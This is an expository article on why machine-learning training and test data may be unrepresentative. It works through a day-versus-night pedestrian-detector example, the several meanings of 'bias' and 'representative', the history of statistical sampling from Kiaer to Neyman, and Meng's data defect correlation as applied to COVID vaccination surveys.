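# Representative training data and the risk of bias and serious flaws in learned systems

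## How a learned system depends on the data it was trained on

Machine learning produces a computer program, called a learned system, from examples instead of written rules. Engineers use it for tasks that people can do without being able to explain how. For example, nobody can write out the rules for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post in every light, posture and type of clothing. An engineer therefore collects street photographs, pays annotators to draw a box around each pedestrian, and has a computer search for a rule that leads from the photographs to the boxes. Because of how engineers fit and test such a system, it may work well on cases that resemble its examples and badly on others, and its makers may see no sign of the problem until people are using it.

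### Fitting and testing

Fitting works by repeated correction. The program starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, at more or less arbitrary values. The computer runs it on some training images, compares its boxes with the annotators' boxes, scores the mismatch, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the score. It then repeats this with more images. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, which introduced a large collection of street photographs from European cities, Braun and colleagues (2018) used 270,000 such rounds to train one type of pedestrian detector.

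This procedure reduces the average mismatch over the training examples, so common kinds of example influence the system much more than rare ones. If a kind never occurs in the training data, the system's behaviour on it is whatever the rule learned from other cases happens to produce. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the *Introduction* to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, therefore ask for examples that are numerous, varied and well annotated.

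A low error on the training examples is weak evidence that the system works, because a program with enough parameters can come close to memorising them. A 1973 textbook quoted in the same book's chapter *Datasets* called the mistake of relying on this evidence "testing on the training data". The usual safeguard is to shuffle the collection, set part of it aside as a held-out test set, fit the system on the rest, and measure its errors on the test set. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, describe the resulting score as an estimate of the expected error on a random future example.

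The safeguard does what its inventors wanted. It catches memorisation, and it has proved a good way of ranking one method against another. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, observes that such rankings often hold up on quite different collections of images, while the accuracy figures themselves do not, even between similar collections. (With language models, which train on huge crawls of the internet, outsiders often cannot tell whether the test questions were in the training data at all.)

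The estimate for a "random future example" holds if future examples come from the same source as the collection, in the same mix. Shuffling does not ensure this. It only makes the two parts of the collection resemble each other, so anything missing from the collection is missing from both. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019), a report for Australia's defence science agency, gives the example of a model built to predict income from a collection that contains only men. The held-out people are also men, so a good test score does not show how well the model will do on women.

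Researchers routinely pool data from different sources before splitting it into training and test sets. One example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that was a standard test in the field for years. In the original version, from the American standards institute NIST, the training digits came from two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high-school students. To make MNIST, researchers pooled the two groups' digits and split them afresh. This made comparisons between methods cleaner, but it also removed a test on a population that had supplied no training examples.

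### A detector by day and by night

Suppose a company trains a pedestrian detector on photographs, 90% taken during the day and 10% at night. The detector errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images. A held-out set of 1,000 images contains about 900 day images, with 18 errors, and 100 night images, with 20 errors. With 38 errors in total, the company reports an error rate of 3.8%.

Now a city buys the detector for vehicles that do half their driving at night. The city's streets, cameras and hours are the operating environment, meaning the people, places, equipment and conditions that a system meets in use. In 1,000 images from the city, the detector makes 10 errors on the 500 day images and 100 errors on the 500 night images. Its error rate is 11%, nearly three times the reported figure, although the program has not changed.

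A bigger held-out test set would not have revealed the 11% error rate in the city. With 10,000 held-out images, the company could estimate its error rate at 3.8%, give or take about 0.4 percentage points. A million images would reduce that margin to 0.04 points, but the estimate would still be close to 3.8%.

Splitting the score by time of day would have revealed the 2% and the 20%, but only if someone had suspected that darkness matters and recorded it for each image. Working out the 11% would also have required finding out how much of the city's driving happens at night. The test score provides neither piece of information. If the collection had held no night images, the company would have measured 2% and had no night score to compare it with.

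Pedestrian detectors behave much this way in tests. Braun and colleagues trained the same type of detector on day images, on night images and on a mixture, keeping the amount of training data and other conditions similar. The scores below are log-average miss rates. A miss rate is the share of pedestrians that the detector fails to find. Any detector can miss fewer people if more false alarms are allowed, so the score averages the miss rate over nine levels of false alarm.

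| Training images | Missed at night (%) | Missed by day (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 33.4 | 14.5 |
| Night | 18.6 | 21.3 |
| Day and night | 23.1 | 14.6 |

Most of the day-trained detector's trouble at night came from its training images, since a detector trained on night images missed little more than half as many people at night. Darkness itself probably explains some of the rest, because the night-trained detector's miss rate at night (18.6%) was still higher than the day-trained detector's miss rate by day (14.5%).

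Newer detectors do better, but they still miss more pedestrians at night than by day. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors trained on daytime images. Among pedestrians who were reasonably large and unobstructed in the picture, both detectors missed 4% by day, while at night one missed 11% and the other 10%. Further training on 4,000 real night images reduced both night-time rates to 7%. The tenfold ratio in the invented example is therefore larger than any in these measurements, though its direction is right.

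The difference between the company's collection and the city's streets is an example of distribution shift, which means that some kinds of cases are more or less probable in use than in the training data. In the worked example, only the mix of inputs changed, while the right answer for each image stayed the same. This special case is called covariate shift, and statisticians can sometimes correct for it by weighting the training examples.

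Shifts also occur between places and over time. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that data representative of Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. The right answers can also change. Keevers gives the example of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which doctors first treated as separate conditions and later saw as parts of a spectrum. A program that sorts patients into one or the other could therefore become inaccurate without any change in the patients. The data alone cannot show which of these shifts will happen. Predicting one distribution from data on another requires strong assumptions about how the two are related, as the chapter *Generalization* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* notes.

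### Three things called bias

People commonly call such failures "bias", but the word is confusing. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of how the word is used, found that the field gives it many meanings, often without defining it. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) reports a similar problem in research on gender and race, where authors often present any difference between men and women as a gender bias. Three meanings matter here.

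Statisticians call an estimate biased if its expected value differs from the true value. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a shop whose predicted delivery times are consistently a few hours too early. In this sense, the company's 3.8% is a biased estimate of the city's 11%. From here on, *statistical bias* means error that leans in one direction and does not shrink as more data of the same kind is added.

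A *performance gap* is a difference in a system's error rates between groups of people or types of case, such as the detector's 2% by day and 20% at night. A gap can exist even when the estimate of the overall error rate has no statistical bias. In a city where a tenth of the driving is at night, the 3.8% estimate would be exactly right, but a pedestrian at night would still face ten times the daytime error rate.

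In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues (2023) compared how often eight pedestrian detectors missed people in different groups. On average, the detectors missed 44% of children and 24% of adults. They missed about 17% of both men and women by day, but 33% of men and 37% of women at night. A test set of only daytime photographs would have hidden this nighttime difference between men and women.

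A performance gap does not by itself show that the training data is at fault. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children partly because children are small, which gives a detector less visual information. Gaps also vary between studies. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how pedestrians' poses affect detection, cites earlier evidence that detectors miss people with darker skin more often, but Li and colleagues found an average difference of under half a percentage point in their data.

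In the third, moral sense, a system is biased if it treats people unjustly. This is called *unjust treatment* here, and error rates cannot settle whether it has occurred. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss a 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which found that in many American cities White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Amazon's defence was that it had chosen the areas on cost and efficiency. Barocas and his colleagues remark that there would have been no similar outcry if the system had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. Whether the racial disparity was unjust depends on whether it was justified and whom it harmed, given the history of segregation in those cities.

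Higher accuracy for a group is little evidence that a model treats that group fairly. A popular research dataset drawn from the 1994 US census is used to train models to predict who earns more than $50,000. A standard model is right for about 85% of people overall, 91% of Black people and 93% of women. It is more accurate for Black people and women because almost all of those in the data earned less than $50,000, so "no" is nearly always the correct answer.

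### Four ways for data to be wrong

"Biased data" is no more precise than "bias", since data can be wrong in several ways that call for different repairs.

Relevant cases may be missing from the data, like the women in Keevers's income model. The cause is usually some form of selection, a process that makes some cases more likely than others to enter the data. The effect on the model depends heavily on what determines selection. If a survey reaches only men, but reaches them regardless of income, the model may still be sound for men. If men with certain incomes are also more likely to drop out, the figures for men are inaccurate too, and Keevers notes that any correction then relies on assumptions nobody can test from the data alone.

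Training data can also include every kind of case but in the wrong proportions, as with the company's detector. Another example is Street Bump, a smartphone app that the city of Boston used to gather reports of potholes. Smartphones were more common in wealthier areas, so reports could be too. Whether proportions are wrong depends on what they are compared with. Suresh and Guttag observe that if a group makes up 5% of the population, it will also make up 5% of a perfectly faithful sample, and the system may still have too few examples of that group to learn from. A sample can be representative in this sense and still be inadequate in another. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller traced the ambiguity of "representative" through decades of usage.

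Labels can mislead even when the right people are in the data. A label is the answer attached to each example, and it often stands in for something harder to measure, as arrests do for crime. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes an American health-care program meant to find the patients in greatest need. Its developers used past health-care costs to represent need, and as a result the program favoured white patients over Black patients.

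Collecting more data may not fix a biased system if the labels are biased too, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with a story about two engineers. The first finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women, so she collects more photographs of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague tries the same remedy on a program that gives female job candidates lower ratings, but nothing changes. His labels are ratings by human assessors, and the ratings in the new examples are biased in the same way.

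The last fault is an accidental cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the collection but does not make it right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had been using position. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels would each have separated the training pictures, and a test set with the same arrangement cannot show which of them a network is using. The paper also describes a system for detecting pneumonia that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a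 metal token visible on the scan, and relied on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

Strictly speaking, sampling is the choice of which cases enter a collection, so only missing cases and wrong proportions are sampling failures. A perfect sample of job candidates would still include the assessors' ratings, with any bias in them. Accidental cues can also remain in a perfect sample. Cows stand on grass most of the time, so a representative sample of cow photographs will teach a system that grass is good evidence of a cow, and the system will then have trouble recognizing a cow on a beach. An engineer can weaken the cue by adding photographs of cows on beaches, but the collection will then overrepresent them.

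## What "representative" means in statistics and in machine learning

A collection of cow photographs can be representative in the sense of matching the world's proportions, or in the sense of having enough of every relevant kind of cow. Adding extra photographs of cows on beaches makes it less representative in the first sense and more representative in the second. Statisticians have used the word in both senses, and in several others, since the 1890s. In four papers in 1979 and 1980, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller gathered passages in which writers called a sample representative and classified them by what the writers seemed to mean.

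### Nine meanings

Their first paper covered newspapers, government documents and other non-scientific writing, the second covered science outside statistics, and the third covered the statistical literature of the time. The fourth told the history of the idea from 1895 to 1939. *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis* (Ochsner, 2021) reports that they found more meanings as the writing became more technical: five in non-scientific writing, the same five and one more in science, and a further three in statistics.

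The table gives all nine meanings, each with an example from machine learning. Most come from *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022), which looked for Kruskal and Mosteller's meanings in papers that introduce new datasets. The examples for "vague term" and "specific sampling method" come from *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021), and the last example is invented.

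| Meaning | What the writer claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General acclaim | The data are good; take my word for it | The makers of a set of questions about time called it representative of "all the possible temporal-sensitive information" |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing made some cases likelier than others to get in | The makers of a collection of German news comments did not filter them by topic, so as not to introduce bias |
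| Miniature | Every relevant group has the same share as in the population | A dataset of animal poses has many images of common families and few of rare ones, as in the wild |
| Typical or ideal case | The chosen cases stand for their group | The makers of a dataset on pain treatment used ten common first names for each race and gender |
| Coverage | Every relevant kind of case is present, whatever its share | The makers of a speech dataset included as many languages as they could |
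| Vague term, made precise later | The word has the meaning that the writer goes on to give | Two researchers call a dataset "user-representative" if every subgroup of users has an equal share |
| A specific sampling method | Someone drew the cases at random | Engineers split a collection at random and expect "a representative sample" in each part |
| Good estimation | The sample leads to accurate figures for the population | Researchers predicting suicide attempts used a survey that oversampled some groups, then weighted it to match US adults |
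| Good enough for a purpose | The data settle this question, if perhaps no other | Three night photographs in which a detector misses a pedestrian refute the claim that it never does |

Ochsner explains the problems with several of these. Nobody can prove the absence of selective forces, because a force may have acted on an attribute that nobody examined. A miniature of the population soon becomes impossibly detailed, since just eight ordinary attributes, such as sex, marital status, region and income level, produce 57,600 combinations, and one person for each would hardly be enough. A typical case may stop being typical, as when a state votes like the whole country in one election but not in the next. If a sample covers the population in unknown proportions, it is unclear how to generalize from the sample to the population.

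Kruskal and Mosteller advised writers not to use "representative" for any of the five everyday meanings, and to state the intended meaning directly. They accepted the word as shorthand, much as "average" is shorthand for a mean or a median, provided that the investigator used probability sampling and the writer describes the sampling procedure. In probability sampling, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample.

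### Kiaer's miniature

Their fourth paper starts its history with Anders Kiaer, the first director of Norway's statistical office, who presented his "representative method" to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Surveys of part of a population were not new, and *A prediction approach to representative sampling* (Thomsen and Zhang, 2023) points out that social and demographic statistics grew out of them. But by the 1890s most official statisticians trusted only complete counts. According to Brewer's *The First Controversy*, Kiaer had been conducting sample surveys for fifteen years or more. He argued that a part could stand for the whole if the investigator chose it carefully to reflect the whole in miniature.

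Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous, and one objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts". A better objection was that Kiaer had no theory. He could show that his samples agreed with the census on matters the census had counted, but he could not explain why they should agree on anything else. He answered with an analogy about a small barrel and a very large one. If samples taken from every part of both show practically the same contents, he thought, further study of the small barrel supports conclusions about the large one. Chasalow and Levy call this hope that a sample will match the population on every attribute at once the "universal representativeness ideal", and consider it unattainable.

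Kiaer had described two different ways of choosing people. One used arbitrary rules, such as the first letter of a surname, so that nobody could favour a particular occupation or class. The other aimed directly for a sample with the right composition. Census figures determined how many people to visit in each county, Kiaer's office picked districts to reflect the main industries, and interviewers had to visit rich and poor homes as well as middle-class ones. Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. nonprobability sampling*, classifies Kiaer's method as purposive, or deliberate, selection. The two approaches can conflict, because an arbitrary rule may happen to produce a lopsided sample.

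In 1903 the French statistician Lucien March suggested that random selection could give partial surveys an objective basis, and the English statistician Arthur Bowley later tried random selection in Reading. By 1925 the International Statistical Institute had accepted sampling, but it let investigators choose between random and purposive selection.

### Neyman's representative method

In simple random sampling, every member of the population has the same chance of selection. In stratified sampling, the investigator first divides the population into groups, called strata, and then draws a random sample from each. In purposive selection, the investigator picks units so that the sample's averages on some known attributes, called controls, match those of the population. Chasalow and Levy repeat a textbook example in which an investigator wants to estimate the average length of people's right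 arms but has measured only their left arms. The investigator chooses people whose left arms are close to the average length, which works because left and right arms are so similar.

In 1926 the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to select about 15% of Italy's 1921 census records to keep before officials destroyed the rest. They chose 29 of the 214 districts so that the sample matched the whole country on several control variables. When they used the sample to estimate the population's natural growth, they judged the first results unsatisfactory and changed how they made the estimate.

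The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman argued in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) that the problem was more fundamental. Purposive selection assumes that the quantity of interest rises or falls in a straight line with the control. Neyman plotted the average income of Italian districts against their birth rate, which was one of the controls, and the line was far from straight. If, for example, districts with middling birth rates were richer than those at either extreme, a sample of middling districts could match the national birth rate exactly and still overstate the country's average income.

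Neyman also objected to sampling a small number of large units. Someone who stakes £100 on a single even bet cannot predict the result, but someone who makes a hundred £1 bets will almost certainly win or lose no more than £15 or £20. In the same way, 3,000 small units are safer than 30 large ones. He thought the Italians could have used the 214 districts as strata and sampled from the 8,354 communes within them.

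Neyman's main contribution was to define a *method* of sampling as representative if an investigator could use it to attach a range, or confidence interval, to the estimate from every possible sample, and if those ranges would miss the true value no more often than a rate fixed in advance. This had to hold "whatever the unknown properties of the population" (quoted in Zhao, 2020, *Sample representation in the social sciences*).

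A sample drawn by a representative method may therefore look nothing like the population. *Statistics and language*, a chapter of an online statistics text, gives the example of five random draws from a symmetric distribution. The chance that all five lie above the average is 1 in 32. Many people would call that sample unrepresentative. But if every random sample had to include values on both sides of the average, the range from its smallest to its largest value would always contain the average, a certainty that no statistician believes five observations can provide.

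### Unequal sampling rates

The new definition also allows an investigator to sample some groups more heavily than others. Bowley had sampled the same proportion of every group, but Neyman saw no need for this.

Suppose a city's vehicles record 90,000 images by day and 10,000 by night, and the city can pay annotators to check 1,000 of them. The pedestrian detector again errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images, so its true error rate is 3.8%. The city draws 500 images at random from each stratum and finds 10 errors by day and 100 by night. The raw error rate is 11%, far too high because night images make up half the sample.

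Weights correct this. The city checked one in 180 day images and one in 20 night images, so each checked day image stands for 180 recorded images and each checked night image for 20. The estimated number of errors is 10 × 180 + 100 × 20 = 3,800 in 100,000 images, or 3.8%. In general, each unit's weight is inversely proportional to its chance of entering the sample, a rule that de Waal and Scholtus (2023) credit to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

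The equal split has an advantage that the single figure of 3.8% does not show. The margins below are in percentage points, and an estimate will fall outside them by chance about one time in twenty.

| How the city draws 1,000 images | Day | Night | Margin on the overall rate | Margin on the night rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 900 | about 100 | ±1.21 | ±8.0 |
| Stratified, in proportion | 900 | 100 | ±1.16 | ±8.0 |
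| Stratified, equal numbers | 500 | 500 | ±1.18 | ±3.6 |
| Stratified, Neyman's rule | 759 | 241 | ±1.05 | ±5.2 |

Sampling equal numbers from day and night makes the city's estimate of the detector's night performance more than twice as precise, with almost no loss of precision in the overall rate. Neyman's rule gives the most precise overall rate by sampling each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, which measures how much the cases within it vary. Here those products are 90,000 × 0.14 for day and 10,000 × 0.40 for night.

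Neyman also cautioned that sampling rates that suit one quantity may be worse than proportional rates for another, so an investigator who does not know what later users will study should sample each group in proportion to its size. This applies to any dataset with many possible uses.

Weighting cannot make up for cases that had no chance of selection. If the vehicles never record after midnight, the sample has no cases from those hours to weight up. Many machine-learning datasets come from web pages or old administrative records, so nobody knows each case's chance of selection. The error then depends on how closely a case's presence in the data is related to the quantity of interest, and statisticians now have a formula for that error.

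### What the makers of datasets mean

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard counted how often papers at two leading conferences in 2021 used each meaning of "representative". They read 108 papers with new datasets from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference with a special track for such work, and 32 from ICCV, a computer vision conference. They used the first six of the nine meanings and added two categories, one for artificial data made to resemble real data and one for papers that gave no indication of what their data represented. A paper could fall into several categories.

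| Meaning | NeurIPS (108 papers) | ICCV (32 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to a sampling method | 108 | 30 |
| Coverage | 66 | 27 |
| Absence or presence of selective forces | 41 | 7 |
| Artificial copy of real data | 18 | 5 |
| Miniature | 15 | 10 |
| Typical or ideal case | 14 | 4 |
| General acclaim | 10 | 2 |
| No indication | 2 | 1 |

Every NeurIPS paper gave some account of how its data were obtained, as Kruskal and Mosteller advised, but NeurIPS required documentation, so this may not reflect their influence. At least two papers described a method without indicating what the data stood for. The popularity of coverage may also be partly due to a standard questionnaire for describing datasets, which the NeurIPS organisers recommended. Its question about representativeness gives geographic coverage as an example.

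The counts record how authors described their data, not what the data contained, and they include disclaimers as well as claims. Most of the papers that mentioned selective forces did so to acknowledge them. One acknowledged that its volunteers came from a single university and were mostly of student age. Another warned that two thirds of its photographs of European churches came from only four countries, probably because their Wikipedia communities are larger and more active.

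### A miniature against a coverage sample

Miniature and coverage are the two meanings that matter most to someone collecting training data, because they lead to different datasets. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared them using 2018 US census survey data on 195,665 working people in California. They trained linear models to predict the logarithm of a person's income from nine attributes, including age, education, working hours, sex and race. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the people for testing and drew training samples of about 31,000 from the rest.

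The miniature sample drew from 54 strata, defined by age, sex and race, in proportion to their size. The coverage samples used two methods. Density sampling gives people a higher chance of selection the further they are from their nearest neighbours in the data, so it favours unusual combinations of attributes. A determinantal point process favours sets of people who differ from one another as much as possible.

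| Training data | Mean squared error | Demographic disparity | Racial diversity of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available people | 0.7912 | 0.2286 | not given |
| Miniature | 0.7915 | 0.2401 | 1.184 |
| Coverage, by density | 0.8321 | 0.1637 | 1.820 |
| Coverage, by determinantal process | 0.7989 | 0.2144 | 1.939 |

The diversity score is the Shannon entropy, −Σ *s* log *s*, where *s* is each racial category's share of the sample. With nine categories, its maximum is about 2.2, which occurs when all the shares are equal. Demographic disparity measures how much the distribution of predicted incomes depends on whether a person is White or Native American. White people made up about 62% of the Californians in the data and Native Americans 0.9%, so a miniature contained fewer than 300 Native Americans.

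The miniature did almost as well as a dataset five times as large. The density sample raised the error by 5% and lowered the disparity by about a third. However, a low disparity is not the same as a small performance gap. A model that predicted the same income for everybody would be useless, but it would have no disparity.

In a second, more informative version of the experiment, the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared how often the models correctly identified the people who did. The rates for White and Native American people differed by 32 percentage points after training on the miniature and by 25 after training on the density sample. Coverage therefore narrowed the gap, though most of it remained, and overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.7% to 75.6%.

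The method of achieving coverage also mattered. The determinantal sample was the most racially diverse, yet its disparity was only slightly lower than the miniature's, and the difference could have been due to chance. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that density sampling helps a small group only if its members differ from the majority in the recorded attributes.

The order changed when they tested the Californian models in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. The density-trained model had the lower error in 41 of these 50 places, and its error was about 4% lower on average. On the $50,000 question, it was more accurate in 43 of the 50, by an average of 1.5%. When they used Massachusetts as the training state instead, the coverage-trained model did worse there and in similar states such as Connecticut and New Jersey, but its error was 3.3% lower on average across all states.

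A miniature was therefore better when the model was used on the population that supplied its data, and coverage was usually better when the model was used on a different one. The gains were small, and they come from one kind of prediction with one simple kind of model. A linear model must fit everyone with the same few coefficients, so giving unusual people more weight makes it fit the majority less well. A more flexible model might lose less accuracy on the majority.

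The choice is easier for a test set. A tester can oversample a small group to measure its error rate, as with the city's 500 night images, and then use weights to recover the overall rate. The same approach doesn't work for training a single model, because weights that restore the population's proportions also restore the majority's influence on the fit.

### Whether to keep the word

Because "representative" has so many meanings, some writers would drop it and speak only of random selection. Others want to use it less often or define it more strictly. The word is unlikely to disappear, if only because the European Union's AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data.

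Chasalow and Levy recommend using the word "representative" sparingly, partly because it lends authority that the data may not deserve. They describe *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The study was meant to cover a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but it left Muncie's growing Black population out of its results. Newspapers and churches received the book as a portrait of America. In machine learning, the related term "representation bias" can mean either wrong proportions or too few examples of a small group. An engineer would restore the proportions to fix the first problem but depart from them to fix the second. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" "can rarely stand alone", though they do not want to ban a word that people in many fields understand.

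Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard would keep the word "representative" but ask more of those who use it than Kruskal and Mosteller did. They do not consider a description of the sampling method enough, because readers cannot judge a method without knowing its aim. They want the makers of a dataset to name the target population (the full set of cases the data should be right about), choose between a miniature, coverage and typical cases, and then measure how well they succeeded. Ochsner is stricter and would not apply the word to any data collected without probability sampling, including "big data". That rule would exclude most machine-learning datasets. He also regards representativeness as a property of an estimate, not of a dataset, since the same data can be biased for one question and sound for another.

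The philosopher Kino Zhao thinks this attachment to random selection does harm. Most social scientists cannot sample at random from the populations that interest them, and a theory that treats all non-random samples as equally bad gives them no reason to improve theirs, so they use whoever is convenient. Zhao notes that 67% of the American studies in a leading social psychology journal in 2007 used psychology students. Even researchers who can sample at random do not rely on randomness completely. The probability sample for the National Comorbidity Survey, a large American study of mental illness, was 47.5% male, while the population was 49.1% male, so researchers gave the men extra weight. Zhao thinks Neyman's theory offers no guidance on which imbalances to correct.

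Zhao's alternative is a balanced purposive sample, which has the same average as the population on every attribute that affects the quantity of interest. The idea comes from the statistician Richard Royall, who treated sampling as prediction: the investigator models how the attributes and the quantity are related, then uses the people in the sample to predict the values of everyone outside it. Royall and a colleague proved in 1973 that balance keeps many such estimates free of statistical bias even when the model is wrong in certain ways. In the Italian case, a sample balanced on both the birth rate and its square could not have consisted only of districts with middling birth rates.

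Neyman's objection still applies, since investigators often study a quantity because they do not know what affects it. Zhao accepts this, but replies that a purposive sampler at least has to state the assumptions, which others can then challenge one at a time. This is an advantage in machine learning, where random selection from the target population is often impossible. But the 1973 result concerns estimates for a whole population and does not guarantee a low error rate for each group within it. It also protects only against imbalances in recorded attributes.

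## What the mathematics says about unrepresentative data

Neyman's method requires knowing each item's chance of selection, which is unknown for most machine-learning datasets. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives a formula for the error in a sample average, such as the share of voters who support a candidate, that holds however the sample was selected. The formula also applies to a system's error rate on a test, because that rate is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the system errs and 0 when it does not.

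### The error of an average

Take a population of N people, n of whom are in the data, so that the fraction sampled is f = n/N. Then:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and ρ is the correlation across the population between the quantity and whether a person is in the data. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to be in the data, and zero if selection is unrelated to the quantity.

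The formula holds however people got into the data, because the gap between the two averages always equals the covariance between selection and the quantity, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Selection is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for a fraction f of people, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f).

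Suppose a country has 230 million voters, half of whom support a certain candidate, and 1% of all voters answer a poll. If 0.95% of supporters answer, against 1.05% of everyone else, the poll has 2.3 million respondents, of whom 47.5% are supporters. It therefore underestimates the candidate's support by 2.5 percentage points. In the formula, the correlation is about −0.005, the middle term is √(0.99/0.01) = 9.95, and the standard deviation is 0.5. Their product is −0.025, which matches the poll's error.

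A simple random sample has a typical error of σ/√n, which equals 2.5 points when n is (0.5/0.025)² = 400. The poll of 2.3 million people is therefore only as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400, and this number is its *effective sample size*. A pollster who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of less than a tenth of a point, but the true figure would be 76 standard errors from the estimate. More respondents would narrow that margin further. Meng describes this as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves" and calls it the Big Data Paradox.

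A correlation of 0.005 would be negligible in most research. It causes such a large error here because random sampling keeps the correlation far lower, at around 1/√N for a population of N people, or 0.00007 for 230 million. Pollsters who sample at random can ignore the size of the population because the correlation shrinks as N grows. Without random selection, nothing makes it shrink, and the error grows in proportion to √N compared with that of a random sample of the same size.

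Large datasets can still be the better choice. Meng compares a random survey of 1% of a population, with a 60% response rate, to administrative records that cover 80% of the population but were never meant as a sample. The records give the more accurate average unless the correlation between being included in the data and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as strong in the records as in the survey. If the records cover only half the population, this threshold falls to about 13 times.

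Researchers can't calculate the correlation from the sample alone, since everyone in it was selected. They also need the true average, which they may learn only later, as after an election. In a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng found an average correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 and found −0.003 after allowing for turnout, even though the survey's 60,000 respondents were chosen to match the adult population on attributes such as gender and race. Before weighting, the 4,222 respondents in Texas had an effective sample size of 19, while the 88 in Wyoming had an effective sample size of 17.

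Chooi also used the 2016 correlation to correct the 2024 figures, which reduced the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the correlation had changed little in eight years, and it might not work again.

### Three vaccination surveys

Meng's formula is true by algebra, and surveys can show how large the correlation gets in practice. COVID-19 vaccination offered a rare chance to measure this, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared those counts with three online surveys of American adults.

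| Survey | Responses | Overestimate of adults with a first dose, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

With a standard deviation of about 0.5, an error of 17 points gives an effective sample size of (0.5/0.17)², or about 9. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size was less than 10 in April. In a population of 255 million adults, a correlation of only about 0.01 between responding to the survey and being vaccinated is enough to reduce it that far.

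The Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and its operators did not weight for education or race. Better weights would not have been enough, since the Census Bureau weighted for both and still overestimated by more than ten points. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did, it overestimated by 2 points, while the Facebook survey at the time overestimated by 11. The main difference was that Ipsos, a polling company, drew its panel at random from postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none.

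*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* made a similar comparison in India and found an average error of 37% for the Facebook survey and 14% for a survey about a tenth of its size. But a small sample does not guarantee accuracy. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two missed the CDC's figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination figures and found that 29 were off by more than chance would explain, 24 of them too high.

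The operators of the Facebook survey objected to an early draft of the American study. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accepted that their survey overestimated vaccination but said they had designed it to detect trends and local outbreaks. If every state's figure is too high by a similar amount, the survey can still show which states are behind. By early May its ranking of the states agreed well with the CDC's (rank correlation 0.8), and by summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank them as accurately. The ranking improved over the spring even though the data defect correlation got worse.

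They also pointed out that some people may misreport their vaccination status. Such errors affect the calculated correlation, although they have nothing to do with who is in the sample. Bradley and colleagues concede this and say that their figure then measures total error. They maintain their position on trends, because both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

The objection about rankings is sound. Meng, like Ochsner, judges data by the question they are meant to answer, and the effective sample size of 9 applies only to the Facebook survey's estimate of one national average.

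The same calculation applies to the pedestrian detector, whose test error rate of 3.8% was 7.2 points below its error rate in the city. A random sample of 19 images from the city would typically have estimated the city error rate as accurately as the company's 1,000 images did.

### What can change between training and use

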